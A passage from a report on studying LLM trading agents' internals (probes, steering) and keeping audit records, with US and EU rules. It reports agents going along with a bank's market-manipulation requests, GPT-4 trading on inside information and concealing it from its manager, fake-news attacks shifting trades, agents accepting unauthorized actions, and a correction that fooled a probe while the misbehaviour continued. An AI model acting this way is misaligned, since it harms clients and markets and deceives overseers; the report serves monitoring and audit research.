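Neither study read the activations of the models that made the trades. DXAP's agents mostly used Qwen3.7-plus through an online service that returns text but no activations, so DXRG used Qwen3.5-4B as a substitute. Most of Xue's measurements used only the agents' written output. In the one test of internal activity, Xue had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, read the decisions of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen2.5-0.5B's activations narrowed before every loss point in both runs, but a simpler analysis of the same Gemini text found narrowing before only 40% of the loss points in that run.

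A substitute model shows what a reader could learn from a text, but not whether the trading model used that information. DXAP's agents used the same median leverage regardless of the asset's volatility. A small model that read the volatility figure might correctly predict which of their positions were in danger, even if the trading model had not used that figure. Barton and colleagues and Xue both acknowledge this limit. A substitute is in effect another risk model, and a firm should judge it against conventional risk models that use the same data.

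Shu and colleagues note that in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI applied sparse autoencoders to their own models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The companies' customers can't do the same because they have no access to the activations. A firm that wants to read its trading model's activations needs an open model, such as the Qwen3-235B behind DX Terminal Pro, and has to run it on hardware the firm controls.

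### Recognizing manipulation and joining it

Margolin avoided the problem by using an open model, Gemma 3 12B, as the silver trader and replaying its saved decisions. The replays don't match the trading runs perfectly, because the trading runs used a compressed version of the model and the replays used a more precise one.

For each of the 300 requests from UBS in the main experiment, Margolin returned to the moment before the agent's reply, asked the model whether UBS was proposing market manipulation, and measured the probability it gave to "Yes". This averaged 16.2% where the agent had traded in the direction UBS wanted and 15.7% where it hadn't, so a monitor that relied on this question would have failed to tell the two apart. The probability was highest at the first request, 45%, which was also where the agent complied most often.

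The agent's unprompted comments were more informative. A keyword search of its reasoning found words such as "manipulation" or "illegal" in 52 of the 245 cases where it didn't go along and in none of the 55 where it did. But the absence of these words didn't reliably indicate that the agent would go along, since they were also missing in the other 193 cases where it didn't.

Margolin then trained a probe to predict, from activations just before the agent's reply, whether the agent would go along with a request. The data covered 1,710 requests from all the experiments, and the agent went along with 286 of them. Margolin trained the probe on some episodes and tested it on others. Its score, AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random request the agent went along with above a random one it didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

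| Requests compared | Activations | Ordinary facts | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.93 | 0.90 | not given |
| On the same date | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| First request only | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The ordinary facts were the wording of the request, its date, and whether the agent had gone along earlier. Across all requests, they predicted almost as well as the activations, because the agent rarely went along after January and the date alone was therefore a good predictor. Comparisons between requests with the same date are more useful, and in those the activations were clearly better predictors.

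Of the three attempts, this is the only one that read the trading model's own internal activity before its decision and predicted new episodes better than ordinary data did. But the ordinary data left out the agent's current position. In the main experiment, agents that already held a position against UBS's wishes were about 15 percentage points less likely to go along with them, so adding the position to the data might narrow the probe's advantage. The result also depended on the type of probe, since a simpler one, based on the difference between the two groups' average activations, did no better than the date alone.

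Margolin also used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features that separated the two groups. None did at layer 12, but 17 to 24 features did from layer 24 onward, and most of them weren't related to the wording of the requests. It isn't known whether these features would also separate the groups in new episodes.

The new episodes also repeated the same story, with the same six requests in the same order. Because Margolin counted any trade in the requested direction as going along with the request, the probe may have learned to detect that the agent was about to sell, whatever its reason. The test could include legitimate orders, such as a client asking the agent to sell silver just as UBS wants the price to fall. If the probe flags those sales too, it detects selling rather than collusion, and a compliance officer could get the same information from the order.

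## Changing a model's internal activity

A probe can predict an agent's trades accurately by reading activity that has no effect on them. Suppose a pattern of activations is strong before large orders. The pattern may make the orders larger, or a headline in the prompt may cause both the pattern and the large orders. To find out, a researcher can keep the prompt the same, change the pattern directly and see whether the order changes. If it does, the headline can't explain the change, because it was the same both times. Tatsat and Shater divide the methods for studying a model's internal activity into observation and intervention because only intervention tests for a cause.

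### How steering works

The most common intervention is steering. The researcher chooses a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the model's list of activations, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

The direction can be a single feature's decoder weights in a sparse autoencoder, or a difference between two averages, such as the average activations before bold orders minus those before cautious ones.

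Suppose the activations are (5, 0), the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the strength is 2. Adding twice the direction gives new activations of (6.2, 1.6). To measure how much of the direction the activations contain, the researcher multiplies the two number by number and adds the results. This amount rises from 3 to 5. Subtracting three times the direction from the original activations instead removes it completely, leaving (3.2, −2.4).

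Any large change to a model's activations can disrupt the model, so researchers need to compare the effect of a labeled direction with the effects of random directions of the same size. In one set of tests on the silver trader, Margolin found that random directions moved the probability of going along with UBS by up to 20 percentage points, so a 15-point shift from a "loss" direction would have been little evidence of an effect specific to loss.

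Adding the direction at several strengths also helps, because an effect that grows with the strength and reverses when the researcher subtracts the direction is unlikely to come only from damage to the model. Finally, the researcher should check abilities that the direction shouldn't affect, and not only whether the replies are readable. Under one of Margolin's strongest interventions, the agent still wrote readable text, but 93% of its reasoning mentioned no price, position, stop-loss order or client.

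### Risk aversion by steering and by prompt

Chen and colleagues, whose "brain scan" mapped the economic features of Gemma 2 9B, also steered the model. They asked it to choose between US Treasuries and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. As they strengthened a feature that a public database labels "avoidance and caution in various contexts", the probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly. When they instead told the model to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse, the probability changed in abrupt jumps. The probability also jumped for GPT-5.5, which they tested only with prompts, even when the instructions differed by a few percent.

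Some of the smoothness comes from how the researchers set the scale. A steering strength of 50% is the amount expected to move the probability halfway from its starting point to 100%. If the model starts with a 20% chance of choosing Treasuries, the target is 60%, a rise of 1.79 in the log-odds. If each unit of the feature adds 0.02 to the log-odds, the researchers add 1.79 / 0.02, or about 90 units. They didn't adjust the prompts this way, so the comparison favours steering. But steering allows finer control, because its strength can take any value.

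A second test asked the model to choose between two projects that the prompt said carried the same risk, so risk aversion shouldn't affect the choice. Project Alpha had a net present value (the value today of its future cash flows, minus its cost) of $12 million, and Project Beta had one of $7 million. The steered model preferred Alpha at every steering strength, but the prompted model switched to Beta, the worse project, once the instruction to be risk-averse became strong enough. Prompts about risk also led the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether bond prices fall when interest rates rise, while steering didn't.

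Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to "concept leakage", in which the prompt changes other concepts along with risk aversion. In the choice between the fund and Treasuries, the largest side effect was about half the size of the increase in risk aversion. In the project test, activity related to capital budgeting fell, while activity related to hedging and beta (exposure to the market) rose. The rise in beta is hard to interpret because the worse project was called Beta. Swapping the two project names would show whether the model was responding to the financial concept or the name.

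The test is good evidence that a risk-averse prompt can do more than make a model risk-averse, but weaker evidence that steering changes only risk aversion. The steering strengths came from the earlier choice, where they did shift the model's answers, so they weren't too small to have an effect. However, Chen and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, and a random direction might also move the model towards Treasuries without changing its choice of project.

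### Investors created by prompt

Many studies simulate investors by describing them in a prompt, as Steven Edwards did with his 100 personas. If a "cautious retiree" buys fewer shares than a "bold trader", the researcher may conclude that risk aversion caused the difference. The leakage results make that conclusion doubtful, because the description may also have changed how well the model compares returns.

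Zhu and colleagues found similar side effects in tasks where attitude to risk shouldn't matter. Their instructions were quite precise. The risk-neutral one, for example, told the model it would pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. In the school-ranking task, where ranking honestly is always best, a risk-averse instruction raised the models' error from 4.2% to about 18.8%. The risk-neutral and risk-seeking instructions also made the rankings worse. In the auctions, the risk-seeking instruction made Claude bid more than the item was worth.

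It is also hard to predict how much such instructions will affect a model. In an auction experiment in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), telling models to be risk-seeking raised the minimum prices they set as sellers, but telling them to be risk-averse hardly changed those prices. The study suggests that the models were already cautious without instructions. A researcher who compared only the risk-averse and uninstructed models might wrongly conclude that risk aversion doesn't affect these prices.

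Prompted investors are still useful for studying the effects of customers' instructions, because real customers also write prompts. To test claims about a trait itself, a researcher can add questions that the trait shouldn't affect, such as a choice between two equally risky projects. If the answers change, the prompt has changed something else too. This check works on commercial models because it doesn't require access to activations.

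### Correcting a Treasury-bill forecast

The exception in Chen and colleagues' comparison with surveys was Gemma's forecasts of the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, which had a correlation of −0.40 with professional forecasts. The largest error came in the 2008 financial crisis, when the model predicted a sharp rise. When asked about a housing crisis, it responded that nervous investors would buy Treasury bills and push up their rates. This is backwards, because demand for the bills raises their price and lowers the rate.

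Chen and colleagues raised the feature most closely associated with quantitative easing, using the same strength for every article from 2000 to 2021. The model then predicted a fall in 2008 and gave the central bank's response as the reason. Its forecasts also closely followed changes in the professionals' forecasts.

They chose the feature after seeing the error, however, and a feature that lowered every rate forecast would also have removed the spike. Forecasts for 2022 and 2023, when the US Federal Reserve raised rates quickly, would be a good test because such a feature would make them worse. It would also help to compare steering with a sentence reminding the model that central banks often cut rates in a crisis.

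### Optimism about news

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Gemma classify 2.1 million Reuters news alerts from 2015 to 2024 as good or bad for a company's stock. It classified 67.6% as good, although the stock rose during the trading day in only 48.7% of cases. They then steered a feature associated with positive sentiment up or down, or told the model how optimistic to be.

| Change | Alerts classified as good | Average return, good news | Average return, bad news |
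|---|---|---|---|
| Steered down | 58.4% | 1.05% | −0.67% |
| None | 67.6% | 0.95% | −0.94% |
| Steered up | 77.4% | 0.83% | −1.38% |
| Prompt for less optimism | 0.0% | 0.66% | 0.33% |
| Prompt for more optimism | 92.6% | 0.54% | −2.21% |

The rows show the strongest settings. Steering changed the share gradually, while the prompt for less optimism made the model label almost every alert as bad news. A portfolio that bought stocks with good news and bet against those with bad news had a Sharpe ratio of 4.24 without steering and 4.51 with downward steering. With the most extreme prompts, the ratio fell to 0.28 and 1.67.

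The improvement from 4.24 to 4.51 may not be statistically significant. With ten years of data, the standard error of each Sharpe ratio is about 1/√10, or 0.32, which is larger than the gain of 0.27. But the two portfolios hold many of the same stocks, so their luck is partly shared. If ρ is the correlation between their returns, the standard error of the difference is roughly:

√(2 × (1 − ρ) / years)

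The gain is twice this error only if ρ is above about 0.91. Chen and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference. They report that the steered portfolio earned a significant positive alpha, the return left after accounting for its correlation with the original portfolio, but a portfolio can have positive alpha without a better Sharpe ratio. For example, if both portfolios had a Sharpe ratio of 4.24 and a volatility of 10%, and their correlation were 0.95, the alpha would still be 10% × (4.24 − 0.95 × 4.24), or 2.1% a year.

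The source of the gain is also unclear. Steering downwards narrowed the gap between the average returns on good and bad news from 1.89 to 1.72 percentage points, and steering upwards widened it to 2.21. The higher Sharpe ratio may therefore come from a steadier portfolio rather than from better reading of the news. The portfolio may have been steadier because the bets against stocks were spread over more companies.

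None of these figures includes trading costs. At a volatility of 10%, raising the Sharpe ratio by 0.27 adds 2.7 percentage points to the annual return, or about one basis point per trading day. A portfolio that opens and closes $1 of long positions and $1 of short positions every day trades $4 a day, so at a cost of 5 basis points per dollar traded, it would pay 20 basis points a day. These costs could wipe out the profits of both versions.

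Look-ahead bias is possible here too, but Chen and colleagues argue that it would affect both portfolios and so can't explain the difference between them. Their argument holds only if steering doesn't change how much the model relies on memory, which they assume but don't test.

### How much a model bets

The closest causal evidence on position size comes from a gambling experiment. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave models $100 to play a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. A player loses 10 cents per dollar bet on average, so the best choice is not to play. When every bet was $10, four commercial models went bankrupt in at most 3% of games. When they could bet between $5 and $100, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 6% for GPT-4.1 mini to 48% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

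In a 2026 version of the study, Lee and colleagues steered two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first worked out the usual bet for each balance and round, because a gambler with little money left may bet a large share of it without being especially bold. They then subtracted the average activations in the rounds with the most cautious bets from the average in the rounds with the boldest.

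Adding this direction raised both models' bets more than adding random directions did. In Gemma, each unit of strength raised the bet by an average of 4.6% of the balance. Removing the direction cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Together, the two tests are stronger evidence that the direction affects bet size than either test alone.

Lee and colleagues also trained a probe on sparse-autoencoder features to predict bold bets. Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations had no clear effect on betting, so they conclude that the direction that predicts bold bets differs from the one that controls bet size. A test in their appendix weakens this conclusion. When they fitted the probe to the raw activations instead, adding its direction raised Gemma's bets from 3.4% of the balance at a strength of −2 to 20.6% at +3. This suggests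 that the problem was the autoencoder rather than probes in general, although they didn't compare the result with random directions.

The evidence for Llama is weaker because Lee and colleagues compared its results with only five random directions and accepted results when as few as half of the replies contained a readable bet. Gemma's directions only partly carried over to two other gambling games. Seven of ten planned tests came out as predicted, one fewer than the pass mark the researchers had set in advance.

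A slot machine offers no choice of asset and no good investments, so a direction in the model's internal activity that controls its bets there may not control the size of its trades. Researchers could test this by adding the same direction while the model reads saved trading prompts. The prompts would need to include some trades worth making, because a direction that merely stops the model from buying would cost money in a market, even if it looked like caution at a slot machine.

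### States injected into the silver trader

Margolin took internal states from text written to evoke loss, gain, blame or credit, and injected them into the silver trader. The agent didn't see the text. Each state stayed on for five full episodes, with 30 requests from UBS in total.

| Injected state | Refused in words | Agreed in words | Traded in the direction UBS wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
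| Random direction | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Loss | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Blame | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Gain | 2 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Credit | 9 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Loss and blame wording had made the agent more likely to go along with UBS, but the injected loss and blame states made it refuse every request. The injected states clearly changed what the agent wrote, but their effect on its trades is less clear. The agent rarely went along even without an injected state, so the drop to zero could be due to chance (p = 0.29). The increase under gain and credit was of borderline significance (p = 0.051).

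The wording and the injected states had little in common inside the model, so their opposite results don't contradict each other. The direction from the loss text was almost unrelated to the one produced by UBS's loss wording. Margolin also predicted that adding the direction from UBS's wording at single decisions would increase participation, but it lowered the probability of participation by 6.4 percentage points compared with random directions. An injected state with a label such as "loss" therefore won't necessarily act like a message about losses.

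### Why one decision can mislead

The same injected states had a very different effect when tested at a single saved decision, in which UBS asked the agent to sell through a client's stop-loss order. The agent did so in one of ten attempts without an injected state and in none with a random direction. It did so in nine of ten with loss, blame or credit, and in all ten with gain. From this result alone, a tester would conclude that the loss state makes the agent collude, but over whole episodes it seemed to make the agent refuse.

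An agent rereads its earlier replies and trades as it works, which can amplify or reverse the effect of an injected state. If the state makes the agent refuse the first request, it reads that refusal before it answers the second. In the single-decision test, the agent had no earlier refusals to read. It had already sold silver towards stop-loss orders that UBS named, which may have made the request seem routine.

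Margolin's tests without injected states support this explanation. When UBS used neutral wording throughout, the probability that the agent's next order would favor UBS was 18%. Changing only the latest request to loss, gain, blame or credit wording raised it to between 25% and 30%. Changing only the earlier conversation raised it to an average of 41%. In another set of episodes, rewriting all the agent's chat replies to agree with UBS raised the probability by 14.6 percentage points.

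The same problem would affect tests of position size. If steering makes an agent buy twice as much at a single decision, the agent might spend all its cash on Monday and then buy less than an unsteered agent for the rest of the week. The tester should run whole episodes with steering on, and also copy the resulting histories into runs with steering off. This would separate steering's direct effect on each decision from the effect of the agent's earlier trades.

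### Uses for an evaluator

Steering can show which of many suspicious features contribute to a behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), of OpenAI, compared a model before and after training that made it misbehave, and picked out the features that changed most. They then steered each feature and had a language model grade the replies, to measure how much the feature contributed to the misbehaviour. A developer could do the same after an update that made a trading agent take larger positions.

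Changing a model's internal activity is less ready for use as a safeguard. Margolin built a direction from the agent's activity when the agent didn't go along with UBS, then added that direction at the first request of each episode. Participation fell from 51% to 45%, compared with 49% for a random direction. At the direct request to sell through a stop-loss order, the correction partly counteracted the injected gain and credit states but not the loss or blame states. After the correction, a probe that had flagged all four states flagged none of them, but the agent still sold in more than 90% of attempts with loss or blame. Evaluators should therefore judge a correction by the agent's orders rather than the probe's score.

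The trading and betting experiments steered only open models with at most 12 billion parameters, so they didn't test whether steering changes a frontier model's trades. Larger models may represent risk differently, or correct for a disturbance that would change a small model's behavior. A brokerage that rents a closed model can't check this, but the model's developer can. The developer could first test steering on the choice between two equally risky projects, using random directions as a control, and then test it on whole trading episodes.

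## Records needed to review a trade

After a bad trade, a risk officer needs to know what information the agent had, why it placed the order, whether it had permission, and what the broker bought or sold. A supervisor may ask the same questions months later, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. A firm that rents a closed model can't read its activations, so it depends mostly on the records it kept at the time.

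The agent's explanation is the easiest record to collect, but it is also the weakest evidence. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4, playing a trader under pressure, learned inside information. In most runs it traded on the information, and it rarely admitted this to its manager. GPT-4 is an old model, but an explanation can also be wrong without any concealment. For example, the reasons Gemma gave for its economic forecasts were sometimes wrong.

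An agent's explanation is still useful as a claim to check. One DXAP agent cited a strategy for three weeks after its owner deleted it. A reviewer could find this error by comparing the agent's explanations with a log of changes to its settings.

### The NVIDIA trade, record by record

The fictional NVIDIA trade that Ren and colleagues use as their example shows what a full review would need. After the altered headline on Day 1, the agent bought 2,000 shares on Day 3 and ordered 1,000 more on Day 5. A complete record of the Day 5 order would contain:

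| Record | Contents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The headline "NVDA upgraded", its source and arrival time, and prices up to Day 5 | What information did the agent have, and was it genuine? |
| Memory | "NVDA outlook positive", stored on Day 1 and linked to the headline | How could a Day 1 headline affect a Day 5 order? |
| Model version | The model, prompt template and sampling settings on Day 5 | What would a reviewer have to rerun? |
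| Explanation | "Upgrade signals upside", with 90% confidence | What reason did the agent give? |
| Order | Buy 1,000 shares, checked against a limit of 3,000 | Was the order within the agent's authority? |
| Approval | The desk head approved the order | Who allowed it? |
| Broker's confirmation | The broker filled 800 of the 1,000 shares | What did the firm actually buy? |

The limit check and the approval both worked as intended here, but the order was still based on a false headline. To discover this, the reviewer has to compare the input record with the original news feed, which doesn't contain the headline. The memory record then shows which other decisions used the same belief, in this case the orders on Days 3 and 5 but not a bond trade on Day 4.

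Records need to show the exact time each input reached the agent, as well as the date. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* points out that when a backtest matches news to prices by date, an agent trading at the market's close receives headlines from later that evening. A reviewer who has only dates could make the same mistake and attribute a 3:55 pm order to a 7 pm headline.

The broker's confirmation reveals a separate error. The agent's figure for its position was 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement showed 2,800. If the agent later sold 3,000 shares to close the position, it would sell 200 that the firm didn't own.

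### What existing studies record

In their November 2026 survey, Ren and colleagues checked which of ten kinds of record each study of trading agents kept. Studies most often kept the agents' reasoning and time-stamped inputs. Only a few linked orders to the agent's intent, recorded human intervention, kept records from a broker or other outside source, or reran decisions on identical inputs. Many studies kept none of the ten.

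The survey treats five records as necessary to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from the order to its intent, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. No study kept more than three of these. Alpha Arena, for example, kept only the inputs, the reasoning and the links between orders and their intent.

The coding is provisional, and Ren and colleagues could read only abstracts or summaries of some studies. A missing record isn't always a flaw, since a contest in which nobody approves trades has no approvals to record. The list of five also seems too short because it leaves out the agent's memory and the broker's confirmation. A study that kept all five records could still miss both the stored belief and the 200-share discrepancy in the NVIDIA example.

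### Ranking the evidence

Ren and colleagues rank evidence roughly as an auditor would. The agent's own account is the weakest, followed by the firm's internal logs, re-performance (rerunning the decision or testing the agent under stress), and model inspection, such as reading activations. Confirmation from a broker, an exchange or a blockchain is the strongest.

Ranking model inspection above reruns is debatable. A probe might detect the upgrade in the agent's activations even if the agent ignored it. Rerunning the decision without the stored belief tests whether the belief mattered. The survey also grades evidence by whether it comes from observation or intervention, and by that standard a well-designed rerun is better than a probe, though steering would also qualify.

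Inspecting a model's activations can't replace the other records of a trade. It can't show whether a headline came from the real news feed, whether the desk head approved the order, or how many shares the broker bought. Inspection after the trade also requires a record of the exact input and model version, because the reviewer needs both to reproduce the activations.

### Rerunning a decision

A rerun is easiest to interpret if the agent usually makes the same decision on the same input. Ren and colleagues describe more than 4,700 reruns of agents on identical inputs in three financial tasks. Frontier models were 50% to 96% repeatable. Models with 7 to 20 billion parameters were almost perfectly repeatable but only 20% to 42% accurate, so a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

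The results also depend on what counts as the same decision. That study, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), notes that an agent can reach the same decision through a different sequence of tool calls. It also distinguishes rerunning an agent on saved tool responses from letting its tools fetch new data. In the NVIDIA case, the reviewer would need the prices the agent saw on Day 5, because a live price tool would return prices from the day of the review.

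A trading agent's replies can be made highly repeatable. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026) describes trading agents whose model ran on a local server at a temperature of zero. The server was also set up so that other requests processed at the same time couldn't affect a reply. Identical prompts produced identical replies in more than 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart.

Rare differences can still add up over a long test. If each reply has a 99.8% chance of repeating, independently of the others, an agent that makes one call a day has this chance of repeating a whole year of 250 trading days:

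0.998²⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

One changed reply can also affect every later decision, because the agent then holds a different portfolio. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), which ran Bitcoin agents five times under each setting, warns that an early difference can have this effect. A reviewer should therefore start by rerunning the decision in question from its saved input, not the whole period.

Rerunning saved decisions is affordable for at least one working system. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes a group of investing agents that made 1,632 logged model calls at a total cost of $455. An experiment that reruns saved decisions with a changed prompt costs tens of dollars. The developers also rerun the unchanged prompt to measure how much the answers vary by chance. The software stored every response from the start but complete inputs only from April 12, so earlier decisions can't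 be fully rerun.

The NVIDIA review needs the same kind of comparison. Suppose the agent buys in 18 of 20 reruns of the Day 5 decision with the stored belief in place. If it also buys in 17 of 20 reruns without the belief, the belief probably had little effect on that order. If it buys in only four of the 20, the belief was probably decisive.

Deleting only the headline would leave the belief in the agent's memory, and the 2,000 shares bought on Day 3 may also be a result of the headline. To measure the belief's direct effect on the Day 5 order, the reviewer should remove the belief and keep those shares in the portfolio. Measuring the headline's total effect requires removing the headline and rerunning everything from Day 1.

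### How often altered news changes trades

Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers wrote fake financial news and refined it based on the agent's reactions. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, and about 27% changed the trade. In another experiment, altering headlines on a single day lowered annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by as much as 17.7. Both experiments involved deliberate attacks, so ordinary mistakes in a news feed may change fewer trades.

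Models differ widely in how they treat suspicious news. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gave three models 300 shares and various news items. After two alarming reports, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in at least 90% of decisions. GPT-5.6 Luna held the shares in 318 of 324 decisions, nearly always to wait for confirmation.

One of the reports was based on a false tweet from a 2013 hack. With the tweet's original wording, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions and usually identified the hack or called the item a hoax. When the researchers changed one name, Gemini sold in 96%. Testing an agent with famous hoaxes can therefore make it look more sceptical than it is.

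Losses are a poor guide to which trades need a review. Ren and colleagues describe an attack on teams of trading agents in which the median loss from a successful attack was zero. A firm that reviewed only losing trades would miss many of the decisions affected by such an attack, so it should also review a random sample of profitable trades.

A reviewer can't tell from results whether an agent used the news, either. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, 29% of decisions cited news as the reason, and the models that traded actively tended to buy stocks with favourable news. Yet their decisions were no worse when the researchers swapped in another company's headlines. The agents reacted to the news without benefiting from it, so a reviewer would have to rerun the decisions with different news to see its influence.

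### What US rules require

From 2011, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 on testing and monitoring their models. On April 17, 2026, regulators replaced it with new guidance, published in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and in Bulletin 2026-13 from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

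The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for not following it. According to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for excluded tools. The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

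On November 4, 2026, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework covers market activities and applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which, following a recent executive order, it calls "super intelligence". Its 16 components include testing, documentation and internal audit. The OCC suggests judging an agent's risk by the possible consequences of failure. A simple agent that can start transactions may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts documents.

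The OCC's supervisory framework creates no enforceable requirements but indicates what examiners may ask about, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners had already begun asking about AI during routine examinations by June. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have a set of questions and risk tiers for their examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

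Brokers must follow the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 on electronic records. Ren and colleagues explain that the rule lets brokers either use storage that nobody can overwrite or keep an audit trail that can recreate any record someone alters or deletes. The rule doesn't settle whether an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning count as records a broker must keep.

### What EU rules require

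The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires investment firms to establish methods for developing and testing a trading algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it. The UK has kept this requirement in its own version, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained how these rules apply to AI in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). The briefing isn't binding, but it describes binding duties. Firms have to timestamp, approve and record every material change, and review their trading systems each year. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for following the rules.

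The briefing recommends considering new tests when a firm changes providers or retrains a machine-learning component. This could be difficult with a hosted language model, because the developer may update it without telling the firm. The firm's contract would need to require notice of updates or let the firm keep using a fixed version.

Human approval doesn't exempt an order from these rules. According to ESMA, trading is algorithmic if a program determines any detail of the order, such as its timing or size, other than where to send it. If the firm in the NVIDIA example were in the EU, the rules would apply to its agent even though the desk head approved the purchase. They wouldn't apply to an analyst model that only pointed out the stock to a trader, if no algorithm then handled the order.

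The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, and companies must keep them for at least six months. The Act doesn't currently classify trading as high-risk, so these requirements may not apply to trading agents.

### What researchers propose

None of the official texts in the survey prescribes a format for agents' records. Ren and colleagues propose a standard record like the one for the NVIDIA order. Auditors could test these records by rerunning a sample of decisions. They also propose using a language model to help review decisions, since people can't read them all. Ordinary software would store the records, rerun decisions and compare the agent's holdings with the broker's. The reviewing model could read these records but not change them, and would have to cite them in its findings. A person would make the final judgement.

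The reviewing model would come from a different family than the trading agent, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. They still could, since different models have misread the same debt covenants in the same way. The researchers haven't tested the full design. They suggest planting known faults in a backtest and counting how many of the affected decisions the reviewer finds.

Such a test may be hard to pass when several agents work together. In a benchmark outside finance that Ren and colleagues cite, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of failed runs, but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

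Another proposal in the survey has software authorize orders instead of the model. The model submits a proposed order in a fixed format, and the software checks the agent's identity, limits and approvals before issuing a code valid only for that order. In a small test, an agent without this protection accepted all 36 unauthorized actions, and one with the rules in its prompt accepted 20. The protected design accepted none and allowed all eight valid orders. It would also have allowed the NVIDIA purchase, which was within the limit and had the desk head's approval.
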